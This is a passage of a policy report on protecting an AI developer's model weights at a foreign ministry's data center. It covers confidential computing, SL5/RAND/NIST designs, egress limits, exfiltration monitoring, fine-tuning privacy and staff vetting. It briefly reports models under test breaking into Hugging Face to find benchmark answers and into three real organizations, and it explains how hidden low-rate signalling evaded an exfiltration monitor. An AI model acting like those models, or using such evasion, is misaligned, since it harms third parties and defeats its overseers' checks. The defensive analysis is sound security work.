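| Rearranging memory | About 1.5 seconds per GPU each time |
| Filler traffic while the model loads | 9 seconds for 8 billion weights, 16 for 14 billion, 36 for 30 billion |

If the loading delay kept growing in proportion to model size, it would add a little over half an hour for the 1.8-trillion-weight model in Brown and colleagues' estimates, which would be acceptable for a machine that rarely restarts. The filler traffic is a weaker defense, since it lengthened the theft of 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over 8 minutes.

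CloakLM relies on a trustworthy host, which is its main limitation at the ministry's site. An operator who controls the operating system can read the map of where each piece of the model is. CloakLM would help most in a rented data hall where the developer runs its own servers and worries about another tenant or a technician with a probe. Jain and colleagues aim only to make theft harder, and they tested existing attacks rather than ones designed to defeat CloakLM. A thief with a complete set of fragments and several months to work on them might do much better than the eight-hour attempts in their tests.

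The most ambitious proposal, from Thiergart and colleagues, is an accelerator that receives encrypted weights, decrypts them only inside itself and encrypts everything it sends out. It would hold its own keys, block the processor from accessing its memory, encrypt its links to other accelerators and resist tampering wherever data is unencrypted. This design would remove the route through the processor that TEE.fail used to reach Nvidia's GPUs.

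Such a chip could still leak weights if someone combined permitted operations in an unintended way. One option the draft cites is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator controls its own memory and attests to the order of its tasks. Another is to run only larger, fixed blocks of code that experts have checked for leaks. Developers could do this without a chipmaker's help, though it would complicate their software.

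Thiergart and colleagues warn that security features take years to build into hardware and that developers need to involve chipmakers early. Their task force wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, so a ministry choosing servers now can't count on such chips. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues also seem to expect slow progress. They ranked confidential computing and a tamper-proof weight module among the ten most important measures, but neither made their list of the ten most cost-effective, which takes into account how hard each would be and how much work is already under way. Government-supported background checks for staff with sensitive access ranked tenth on that list.

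### The cryptography underneath

Attestation and key release depend on public-key cryptography, in which each party keeps a private key secret and has a matching public key that anyone may see. The chip signs its attestation document with its private key, and the key service checks the signature with the chip's public key. The service then encrypts the weights key with the loader's public key. The weight file itself normally uses a different kind of encryption, in which the same secret key encrypts and decrypts the file.

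A break in public-key cryptography could therefore give an attacker the key to the weight file in two ways, although it would not decrypt the file directly. An attacker could forge a chip's signature and request the key, or an operator who had recorded an earlier key release could decrypt the recording. Replacing the broken algorithm prevents new forgeries but does not protect keys in recordings the operator already has.

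This became a practical concern on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods the internet relies on. The flaws are mathematical, so a routine patch would not fix them. The companies said the flaws were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which NIST, the US standards agency, chose to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

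The statement leaves out most of what a developer would need to judge the risk to its weights. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the US government has identified the affected standards or said whether the discoveries break or only weaken them. The statement also omits the resources an attack would require. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, which makes it harder to guess how soon someone else might repeat them. They do point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

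On December 2 the NSA told operators of sensitive US systems to find and remove several common encryption methods. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used family of public-key methods, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He thought RSA and a larger curve, P-384, might be safe as a temporary measure. But Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the NSA's guidance doesn't say anyone has broken these methods, and that none of them was approved for US national security systems anyway. Valsorda's reading is plausible, and a careful developer should plan for it, but nobody with access to the findings has confirmed it.

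There is also a little doubt about the replacements. Shortly before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published separate research on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. The company said the results have no practical consequences today but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (quoted in Matishak and Martin). NIST (2026) reviewed that research and remains confident in its standards, which are still the best choice available. The joint statement says the newly found weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results.

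At the ministry's site, the developer can change the connections and the key service fairly easily by updating their software. The chip's attestation signature may be harder to change, since the signing key and method can be built into the hardware. The NSA warned that organizations that buy equipment without quantum-resistant protection may later have to replace it at great expense. Before anyone orders servers, the developer should find out which signature method each chip uses and whether an update can change it. The ministry's own systems also have to change, which could be slow. Even the US government has given its agencies until 2030 or 2031 to change their most important systems.

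In the meantime, the developer should use post-quantum encryption when it releases decryption keys, as Valsorda advises for all confidential traffic, because someone could record the traffic today and decrypt it later. Recorded questions from the clinics, and fine-tuned weights that contain traces of patient files, need this protection for much longer than the base model does. Open models will probably have long overtaken any weights that someone decrypts in 2032, so the developer may not lose much, but a patient's diagnosis will still be private then.

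## Could a data center built to resist state attackers be run anywhere?

A company could reproduce most of the engineering in another country, but no published design would protect a data center from its host government. Chips that can safely hold weights in a building someone else controls are still years away, so a developer worried about state attackers has to secure the whole site. Three American documents from 2026 describe how to do this, though for sites with very different purposes.

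### The SL5 Task Force's isolated network

Thiergart and colleagues list 43 requirements in their draft standard for SL5, last updated on June 4. They assume an attacker equivalent to about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public. This attacker can use access that a state has built up over decades, and can spend years and up to $1 billion on an operation. That budget is 100,000 times the one RAND assumes for its OC2 attacker.

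Thiergart and colleagues' design uses an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Researchers work and AI models run experiments on this network, but the weights stay in smaller, more isolated areas called weight enclaves. All training, fine-tuning and inference with a protected model takes place in an enclave, on machines that run only programs the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody may write or try out code in an enclave.

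Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and no network may directly connect one enclave to another. Data too big for the enclave's egress limit has to travel on encrypted drives. The wider network can include other data centers and even remote offices if they meet the same building rules. Traffic between sites goes through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this is enough to secure long-distance links against state attackers. A site abroad would make this problem worse, since its link to the developer would probably cross several countries.

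The building rules come from US standards for rooms where intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Staff enter through a pair of interlocking doors and can't bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Computers give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing, so the racks holding the weights must weaken those signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether racks need the full 100 decibels, or whether an enclave should be a rack, a room or a whole building.

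This design covers development and internal use, so it doesn't directly apply to a public service abroad. It is mainly intended for a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose models might be worth more used internally than sold to customers. A clinic, for example, couldn't send a question to an air-gapped network. Even if it could, the question, like all outside data, would have to wait in a separate area until automated screening cleared it, and a person would have to review anything suspicious. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no screening method yet works reliably against sophisticated attackers.

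### RAND's data center for running finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is closer to what the health ministry needs. It proposes purpose-built SL5 sites that run trained models and protect them from the most advanced state attackers. The design relies on partitions, data diodes and formal methods.

Partitions divide the system into parts that can exchange only certain kinds of message, so an intruder who takes over the part that receives questions has no easy path to the part that holds the weights. A data diode is a link that physically carries data in only one direction, for example because one end has only a transmitter and the other only a receiver. Formal methods prove mathematically that a component meets its specification for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs that someone tried. RAND would apply them to the rules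 that govern messages between partitions.

At the ministry's site, a nurse's question might come in through one diode and the answer go out through another. An attacker couldn't send commands in along the answer line or pull weights out along the question line. But the attacker could still send a malicious question and hide stolen data in the answers, so the site would also need an egress limit. The proofs cover the component only as its engineers designed it, and a bribed technician could replace it with a different one.

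In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) explain how they arrived at a similar design. Comer works at RAND, so the two projects are probably related. Comer and Young began with the steps in running a generic AI data center, removed every step and feature they could do without, and then defined what each remaining controller may and may not do. The result is a custom site with fixed software, no networking, strict limits on what people can bring in, and as few staff on site as possible. It runs intermittently, so users have to accept delays.

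Under these restrictions, the model couldn't search the web or look up live records, and the developer couldn't improve the software every week. RAND says that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The ministry could have patient files summarized overnight at such a site, but a nurse with a patient in the room can't wait for a service that might be paused. RAND's design may be less strict than Comer and Young's about pausing the service, since emergency responders can't wait either.

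### NIST's analysis of ordinary AI data centers

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), NIST draft SP 800-239, examines the kind of data center that companies already build and divides it into four zones. The nurse's question would arrive in the access zone, where a gateway checks who is asking and passes the question on. The computing zone runs the model, the storage zone holds weights and data, and administrators configure and monitor everything from the management zone.

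NIST already has security guidance for scientific supercomputers, so Guo and Tomlinson looked for threats that it doesn't cover well. AI data centers take requests from many more outsiders than these supercomputers do, often share chips among customers, and exchange more data with other systems. Guo and Tomlinson describe a "trust dilemma" in which users want privacy, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators have to protect the site from both groups' software.

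Two threats are easy to overlook at a foreign site. The first involves the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer in each server that lets administrators restart the server and replace its firmware remotely. An attacker who controls it may be able to plant malicious firmware that remains after the hard drive is replaced. A developer that rents space therefore needs to know who can reach the network connecting these controllers, even if it owns the servers. The second threat is that some defective chips pass factory tests but occasionally make arithmetic errors without reporting them, so a clinic could receive a wrong answer from a model nobody has tampered with.

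Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging every question and answer, making users and programs prove their identity for each request, and checking firmware with trusted hardware. They also want a person to approve critical actions, such as putting a new model into service, and operators to plan for hardware failures and design security in from the start. High-security sites could limit how fast data moves through their gateways in both directions.

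This advice is sound but general, and it sets no thresholds that a site could pass or fail. Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft also leaves out the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel, which a related project will cover. Those areas depend most on the host country, so a developer can use the draft to question an operator but not to choose a country.

| | SL5 draft | RAND's secure inference data center | NIST draft |
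|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker assumed | About 1,000 experts with years and up to $1 billion | The most advanced state attackers | No single benchmark; includes spies, state-backed groups and insiders |
| Outside customers | None; development and internal use only | A few, mainly in national security and emergency response | Many, through a gateway |
| Staff | Fully vetted people working in pairs | Restricted physical access; as few people as possible in Comer and Young's version | Left to a related project |
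| Readiness | Early draft; the goal is 2028 or 2029 | Buildable now, according to RAND, but still needs detailed design and prototypes | Draft; public comments closed September 25, 2026 |

### How to set an egress limit

An egress limit may be the easiest of these protections to use at an ordinary serving site. It works against any method of sending weights over the network, including methods nobody has thought of. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the example that if only 10 gigabytes can leave a data center, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even when no one notices a theft. They don't give a figure, because the right limit depends on the size of the model and the attacker the developer has in mind.

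The ministry's 5,000 health workers normally generate about 150 megabytes of traffic a day. The developer could set the limit at twice that, 300 megabytes a day, to allow for busy days. A thief who used all the spare capacity every day would need about six and a half years to send out a 3.6-terabyte model compressed tenfold, or about two years if it were compressed 32-fold.

The same method fails for a very large service. A single site that sent ten pages a day to 100 million people would need a daily output limit of at least 3 terabytes, and an attacker could extract the tenfold-compressed model within that limit in about three hours. Thiergart and colleagues state that, for the method to work, the model has to be much larger than the outputs that leave the enclave.

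Developers can lower the limit by sending less data. Text compresses very well, usually much better than weights do. If the ministry's site could compress its answers fivefold and reduced the limit to match, the six and a half years would become 33. The site can also delete the model's private reasoning before sending an answer. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the machines that hold the language model physically separate from those that add images or sound, so that only the language model's output crosses the tighter boundary. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes a more drastic option, in which the most capable model sends only very short answers to a weaker model, which then writes the full text for the user. The weaker model could have a looser limit because losing it would matter less.

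The developer can also control which messages leave. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends letting a message out only if it matches an incoming request, so that a thief inside the system can't start a transfer without outside help. It also reports that Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic.

Another check, inference verification, tests whether the answers are what the model should have produced, because hiding data in an answer changes some of its words. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a version that can check every response while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm low. On four models, this version quickly caught simulated thieves who didn't know the random numbers the model uses to choose words. Some simulated thieves who knew those numbers and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token went undetected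 for 250 responses.

Such a thief could hardly steal the weights directly, because at 0.03 bits per token, sending out the compressed model in the ministry's answers would take roughly 7,000 years. But a 256-bit decryption key would fit in about a dozen pages of text, and the thief could use it to decrypt a weight file copied earlier. The software that loads the weights should therefore erase the key from memory as soon as it has decrypted them.

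A dishonest operator can bypass these protections by plugging in another cable or walking out with a drive. An egress limit works only if every connection out of the room goes through it and someone trustworthy controls the room, so the developer still has to consider the people and the building.

### What depends on the host country

The developer can provide some of what these designs require, and its home government might help with more, but the rest depends on the host government.

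| Requirement | What the company can bring | What its home government could add | What the host government controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted builders | Designers, supervisors, ready-made shielded racks | Construction standards and inspectors | Work permits and building inspections |
| Vetted staff | Experienced employees from other sites | Security clearances | Visas, local police records, limits on monitoring staff |
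| Clean supply chain | Inspected servers and spare parts | Equipment reserved for government contractors | Customs inspections |
| Armed response | Alarms, strong doors, private guards | Very little without the host's consent | Permission to carry weapons; police and soldiers |
| Threat intelligence | Its own monitoring and commercial reports | Warnings from secret sources | Warnings about local groups and suspects |
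| Freedom from compelled entry | Keys held abroad, machines that erase their secrets | An agreement with the host | Whether its officials stay out |

Trusted builders matter because a hidden cable or a gap in the shielding is hard to find once the walls are finished. A company could reduce the risk by flying in its own supervisors and using preassembled racks, but local firms would probably still pour the concrete and connect the power. The surrounding land matters too, because someone who rented the building next door could listen for radio signals from the data center for long periods.

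Staffing such a data center would be hard. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorized people to be present at all times in the areas that hold protected systems, which would take at least nine full-time employees, before allowing for holidays or illness. A company could send staff from its home country for a few years at a time. If it hires locally, it depends on local records to vet people, and Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet worked out how to screen people outside the United States to an equivalent standard. They doubt that private vetting is enough even within the United States.

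The supply chain depends less on the host. Most AI servers come from the same few manufacturers wherever they end up, and the developer can X-ray and test them on arrival. Customs officers could still tamper with a shipment, and a site that runs out of trusted spare parts might buy local ones. Some of the best equipment is available only with American help. For example, the NSA certifies encryption devices for government agencies and their contractors that meet stricter standards than anything an ordinary company can buy. An American developer might get access to these devices through a government contract, but it's unclear whether it could then install them in a foreign ministry's building.

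Thiergart and colleagues adopt the US intelligence agencies' alarm response times of 5 minutes if the protected material is accessible and 15 if staff have locked it in approved containers and left. A running server full of usable weights seems closer to the first case. Guards who live on site could meet the 5-minute limit in any country, and in a city with bad traffic they may be the only ones who could. But local law decides what weapons they can carry, and the police or army would still have to deal with a large armed group.

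A company can learn from threat intelligence which supplier or employee a foreign agency is targeting. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the American policy institute IAPS, recommends that the US government set up a way to share such intelligence with AI data center companies, at least on a voluntary basis. Even a good arrangement might not work well abroad, since agencies may refuse to send secret warnings to a site with foreign citizens on staff. The host country's own agencies may know more about local threats, but a developer that suspects those agencies of wanting the weights can't rely on their advice.

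No design can prevent compelled entry. Police with a warrant, or soldiers without one, can walk through both interlocking doors and order the staff to cooperate. Holding the encryption keys abroad helps only if the machine is switched off when officials seize it. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that chips could erase sensitive data when they detect tampering, but this would also stop the clinics' service, and a local prosecutor might call it destroying evidence. An agreement between the two governments could treat the site somewhat like an embassy, but it would protect the weights only as long as the host government honored it.

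An isolated data center depends little on a country's cyber defenses, such as its national incident response team or ministry password policies, but heavily on its police, courts, customs and political stability. A friendly, stable country with poor cybersecurity could therefore be a better location than a country with excellent cybersecurity and an intelligence service that wants the weights. If the host government is the likely attacker, the only reliable protection is to keep the weights out of the country.

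Locating a data center in the United States does not guarantee its security either. A report covered by Perrigo (2025) in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* argued that even the new data centers being built there are vulnerable to Chinese espionage. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the U.S. government should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than leave it to the companies. If it did, American sites would gain an advantage that would be hard for foreign sites to match.

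### Cost, lost flexibility and years of preparation

Companies have good reasons to object to sites like these. Shielded rooms, duplicate encryptors and intensive vetting cost money and slow everyone down. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues about protecting research ideas, found that resisting highly capable states could also mean restricting employees' travel, communication and remote work. Skilled engineers may not accept those conditions, especially if the job is far from home.

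Thiergart and colleagues reply that such an attacker makes drastic measures necessary, and that engineers can adapt many of them to make the work easier. They also limit the full requirements to models that a developer judges dangerous or valuable enough, so other systems can stay outside the enclaves. Comer and Young argue that security can be balanced with users' needs, and that agreeing on the overall strategy first saves money. They report that this let people make decisions in two days instead of two months. That is encouraging, but it measures how fast people agreed on a design, not what the building would cost.

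The loss of flexibility is harder to address. RAND deals with it mainly by recommending its design for a few special purposes, which leaves out most commercial customers. Thiergart and colleagues propose that the protected model write high-level plans for less capable models outside the enclave to carry out. This might also work for the ministry's clinics, with a strong model giving brief advice on difficult cases and a weaker one handling routine questions. The ministry would have to test whether this gave patients worse answers.

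The two groups seem to disagree on lead time. RAND considers its data centers possible today with proven technologies, while Thiergart and colleagues want chip features that nobody sells yet. Gekker and colleagues are closer to the second view, since they think current chip protections were not built for sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. The groups may differ partly because RAND's design does much less. A site with fixed software, few connections and hardly any visitors can rely more on isolation and less on the chip. RAND also recommends that organizations begin detailed design and prototyping, so its claim that these data centers are possible doesn't mean that one has been built.

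Thiergart and colleagues argue for starting early because of the long wait. They want developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if the buildings, hardware and trained staff are already in place. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo similarly argues for a national program that would give the United States the option of SL5 if it becomes strategically important. IFP, the think tank that published Nevo's proposal, also recommends testing guidelines for protecting weights in a government facility. If these plans go ahead, the first working examples will probably be in the United States, and a country with weak institutions would be copying a design that others had already tested.

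The ministry may not want to wait that long, but changing a finished building would be expensive. It could ask for one small hall with a continuous barrier, controlled entrances and room for shielded racks, and run an ordinary model there for now. The developer could add the stricter equipment later if it became willing to send a more valuable model.

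## Who should have access to the site, the fine-tuned weights and the test data?

Each person who works with the ministry's model should have only the access their job requires. Even in a shielded hall, people have to replace failed parts, update software, and fine-tune and test the model, but few of these jobs require a copy of the weights. Unneeded access gives more to anyone who bribes an employee or steals their password.

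### Technicians, administrators and ministry staff

Local technicians need physical access to the hardware but not logins. A technician left alone with an open server could steal a drive or install an interposer, the device that researchers used to extract attestation keys. The best control is an escort. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires anyone without the highest staff clearance, including a vendor's technician, to stay with someone who has it, and requires the site to log everything the visitor does. The escort has to understand the work, because a guard who doesn't know server hardware won't notice an extra part. The developer can make escorting easier by having technicians swap whole servers without opening them, and by destroying old drives on site.

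The operator's remote administrators restart machines, install updates and watch for faults. An intruder who takes over one of their accounts can interrupt the service and may be able to reach the weights. Making credentials expire after an hour limits how long an intruder can use a stolen one. A hardware login key, a small device the administrator has to plug in or tap, stops a thief who has only a password. Neither measure helps if the intruder controls the administrator's computer and waits for the administrator to log in.

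Two people should have to approve risky actions, such as releasing the key that decrypts the weights, installing new software or giving someone administrator rights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting a cryptographic secret so that neither person can act alone. Two colleagues on the same night shift could collude, so at the ministry's site one approver should work for the developer abroad. In an emergency, one person should be able to disconnect the model, because a theft could finish while they wait for a second approval. Reconnecting it should require two people to agree.

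An administrator who controls the logs can delete the record of a theft, so the site should send its logs out of the country as it writes them, to storage that local staff can't alter. Since patient records can't leave the country, these logs should list who did what and when, but leave out the text of questions and answers. The logs should also count toward the egress limit, or a thief could get around it by hiding weights in them.

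The developer also needs a way to shut off the model without the operator's help. It can cancel credentials and withhold the key. To stop machines that are already running, it can use a loader that erases the weights when it can't renew its permission. If the loader has to renew every few hours, the clinics will lose the model whenever the line abroad fails for longer than that. The ministry may fear that the developer would use the cutoff in a payment dispute or because its home government ordered it to. A contract can restrict the cutoff to suspected theft or misuse, but it won't bind a foreign government.

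Doctors and nurses only need to ask questions and read answers. Their accounts still give access to patients' files, and many stolen accounts would help someone distill the model. The ministry can restrict each account to one clinic's patients and a set number of questions a day. Officials may want more, such as evidence that the developer isn't taking patient data abroad. Letting them read the logs and veto software changes would meet much of that need without giving them administrator rights.

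### People who fine-tune the model

The people who fine-tune the model choose patient files, run the training and check the results. They can do this without downloading any weights if the developer lets them submit training jobs that run at the site and leave the fine-tuned weights there. Those weights need their own protection because they can reveal the patient files used to train them. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that a base model learns from a massive dataset in few passes, while fine-tuning often repeats a much smaller one. The fine-tuned model therefore memorizes individual records more strongly.

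Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how many times a private detail must appear in training data before an outsider can extract it. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to the training data, each repeated between 1 and 50 times, and fine-tuned four small models. The attacker could only query the models but knew the text just before each missing detail. The table gives the number of repetitions at which the attacker first recovered at least half of the details.

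| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With clipping | With differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | Not reached |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | Not reached |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | Not reached |
| VaultGemma-1B | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

Clipping limits how far any one example can change the model. Differential privacy, in the form tested, also adds random noise, and with it the attacker recovered nothing from any model. The noise made the models less useful, to varying degrees. VaultGemma may have lost less usefulness than the others because Google had also used differential privacy in its original training.

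A patient with diabetes can easily appear in ten records, so the ministry should strip out names, phone numbers and identity numbers before training. The risk could be lower than in this experiment, because the researchers trained their models to produce personal details as part of a task. It could also be higher, because all four models were much smaller than current ones, and larger models tend to memorize more.

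Differential privacy comes with a mathematical guarantee. For any two sets of training data that differ in one record,

chance of a result with the record ≤ e^ε × chance of that result without it + δ

Here ε sets the strength of the protection and δ is a small chance of failure. Noor and colleagues used an ε of 5, which means a result could be up to about 148 (e^5) times as likely with the record as without it. That is a weak guarantee, though the measured protection was much stronger. The guarantee also covers only one record at a time, so it is weaker for a patient who has many.

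If the ministry fine-tunes a model on files from HIV clinics, an attacker may be able to learn someone's diagnosis without recovering any text, because knowing that the person's file was in the training data reveals it. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, tested attacks of this kind, mainly on a model with 1 billion weights. They scored each attack by how often it ranked a record from the training data above one from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

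| Protection during fine-tuning | Average score of the strongest attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 8 | 0.73 to 0.78 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 0.1 | 0.61 to 0.64 |

That attacker had trained a similar model on data from the same source. Few outsiders could do this, but a ministry employee might. A weaker attack, which used only the base model for comparison, scored between 0.51 and 0.55 on average at an ε of 8. Differential privacy therefore seems to protect well against outsiders but only partially against insiders.

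Most fine-tuning for a customer like the ministry would probably use LoRA, which leaves the base weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. In the tests by Marek and colleagues, the add-on had about 1 million weights, a thousandth as many as the full model. LoRA may reduce memorization, but *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that it concentrates specialist knowledge in a file of a few megabytes, which is easy to steal.

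An egress limit that protects the base model is much less effective for such a file. If the same ratio held for the 3.6-terabyte model, the add-on would be 3.6 gigabytes. A thief using the spare capacity under the ministry's limit of 300 megabytes a day could send it out in 24 days, compared with six and a half years for the whole model after tenfold compression. An add-on works only with the base model it was trained for, which offers some protection if that model is closed, but a thief can download an open one.

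Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, even when nobody intends it to, according to earlier research cited in *Sleeping Secrets* (2026). The developer should therefore repeat its safety tests after every round of fine-tuning. It should run them inside the country, since the model's answers might contain patients' details.

It's often unclear who owns the fine-tuned weights, because the developer made the base model, the ministry supplied the files and a contractor may have done the training. The contract has to specify who may copy the weights, who can order their deletion and what the ministry keeps if it changes supplier. An add-on for a closed model would be worthless without that model, so the ministry should at least keep the cleaned training data and the training settings, which it could use to fine-tune a different model.

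### Outside evaluators and their test data

Outside evaluators test whether the model is accurate and safe by questioning it. They rarely need the weights, although some want the safeguards switched off to see what the model could do without them. They should work on a separate running copy that uses invented patient records and has no connection to the clinics, and their accounts should expire when the test ends.

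The test material can be more dangerous than the access. Evaluators may hold questions about making weapons, prompts that got past a model's safeguards and descriptions of unfixed flaws. They may also hold secret test questions. If these leak and a developer trains on them, even by accident, the model's next score will overstate its ability. Models under test may look for the answers too. According to Fortune (2026), the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for solutions to ExploitGym, a hacking test.

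A test question fits on a phone screen, so an egress limit won't keep it from leaking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with research ideas, which can leak through a conversation or a glance at someone's monitor. The experts they consulted thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit weaknesses in people and procedures. Their main remedy is compartmentalization, meaning that few people hold the complete secret. The ministry could give each evaluator only part of the test set and keep another part unused for a later year. It could also word some questions differently in each copy, so that a leaked question could be traced to the copy it came from.

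Two linked incidents in the spring of 2026 are good evidence that contractors are a weak point. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed a breach connected to LiteLLM, a widely used tool for linking applications to AI services. A hacking group had planted credential-stealing code in LiteLLM, and Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes from Mercor, including source code. Mercor did not answer questions about that claim.

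According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the breach, and two other customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, opened investigations. All three had reason to worry that the attackers had learned something about how the companies train their models.

Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to about 40 companies because of the model's hacking ability. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat were using it on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group reportedly guessed the model's online address from information leaked in the Mercor breach weeks earlier. They reportedly still had access when the story appeared.

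An Anthropic spokesperson said the incident stayed within the contractor's systems, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*. Nobody has suggested that the group copied the weights. But an address that outsiders can guess doesn't protect a model, and a contractor's login shouldn't give access to a model that the contractor isn't working on. At the ministry's site, each account should be limited to one person, one device and one task, and the developer should be able to see all the accounts in a single list.

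Test partners can also cause security incidents by mistake. In a review published in July 2026, Anthropic found that machines at its testing partner Irregular were connected to the internet, although both companies believed they were not, and that models under test had broken into three real organizations. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises customers to check that their contracts require evaluation companies to report such incidents. It also warns that logs no one queries are only a record of the past.

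A government AI institute that tested the ministry's model would hold the same kinds of material. Its official status is little evidence of how well it stores that material. The ministry should ask an institute the same questions it would ask a private company: who can open the results, which country they are kept in, and when the institute will delete them.

### Staff vetting and its limits

Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to what each job gives access to. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The examples in the last column are suggestions for the ministry's site.

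| Level | What the SL5 draft requires | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal checks, account audits | The operator's office staff |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs | Administrators who can't reach the weights |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and with references, notice of travel | Engineers who maintain the loader |
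| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring, restrictions after leaving the job | Escorts and people who approve key release |

The site would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Even someone at SenL-4 would need an escort near the protected machines.

Background checks depend on records. Gekker and colleagues explain that ordinary commercial checks cover little more than criminal records and past employment. Government clearances also examine debts, foreign contacts, travel and drug use, and applicants who lie can face legal consequences. In a country where courts keep paper files, many people work for cash and employers close without leaving an archive, even a commercial check may find nothing, whether the applicant is honest or has committed crimes that nobody recorded.

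Spies can pass background checks even where records are good. Gekker and colleagues mention North Korean operatives who got IT jobs in the United States with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. Privacy law may also limit how closely an employer can monitor staff, as Thiergart and colleagues note of California and Illinois, and a host country may have stricter or unclear rules. Where records are thin, the operator can interview former colleagues in person and start new employees on work that gives them no access to the hall. These measures take time and would not expose a well-prepared spy.

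Vetting also creates records that can be stolen. After the Mercor breach, workers sued over the alleged exposure of recorded job interviews, facial scans and screenshots of their computers, according to the Wall Street Journal article *USA* (Bindley, 2026). A file on a technician's debts and relatives abroad would be much more useful to a blackmailer than this material. If the operator kept such files on a poorly defended network, vetting could increase the risk of blackmail. Where the law allows, it may be safer to keep only the vetting decision and its date, and destroy the technician's answers.

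Vetting could also turn into discrimination by nationality. The US guidance reproduced in the SL5 draft lists citizenship and nationality among the criteria for screening outside developers. A foreign company could easily end up giving every trusted job to citizens of its home country, while local engineers need an escort in their own country's data center. That would be unfair to the local engineers and bad for security. The site would depend on a few foreigners who might all leave in a crisis, and it would lose the people most likely to notice that a visitor's story doesn't make sense.

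Still, it is reasonable to ask about foreign ties. A government can threaten an employee's parents if they live under its control, and refusing to ask about this wouldn't protect the employee. But citizenship is a poor guide to who is vulnerable to pressure, since a citizen of the developer's country may have family abroad or large debts and a local engineer may have neither. The operator should ask everyone the same questions about specific pressures, write down its criteria and let rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the company. ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), issued by the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, tells vetting staff to treat people with fairness, dignity and respect and forbids unlawful discrimination. These rules are a sensible minimum, but they offer little protection where local law permits discrimination.

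The two-person rule, escorts and expiring credentials apply to everyone, regardless of nationality. Relying more on these controls reduces the need to guess who is loyal.

### An access plan for the ministry's model

Suppose the developer rents a locked hall in a local data center, and the ministry has fine-tuned the model with an add-on trained on its case files. The plan below falls well short of SL5 because nobody stays in the hall around the clock. The staff numbers and time limits are invented.

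| Who | What they can do | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| 6 local technicians | Swap whole servers during booked visits | Two escorts, one of them employed by the developer; old drives never leave the hall |
| 4 remote administrators | Restart machines and install approved updates | Hardware login keys, one-hour credentials, the developer's approval for new software |
| 5,000 health workers | Ask about patients at their own clinic | Daily question limits, automatic logout on shared computers |
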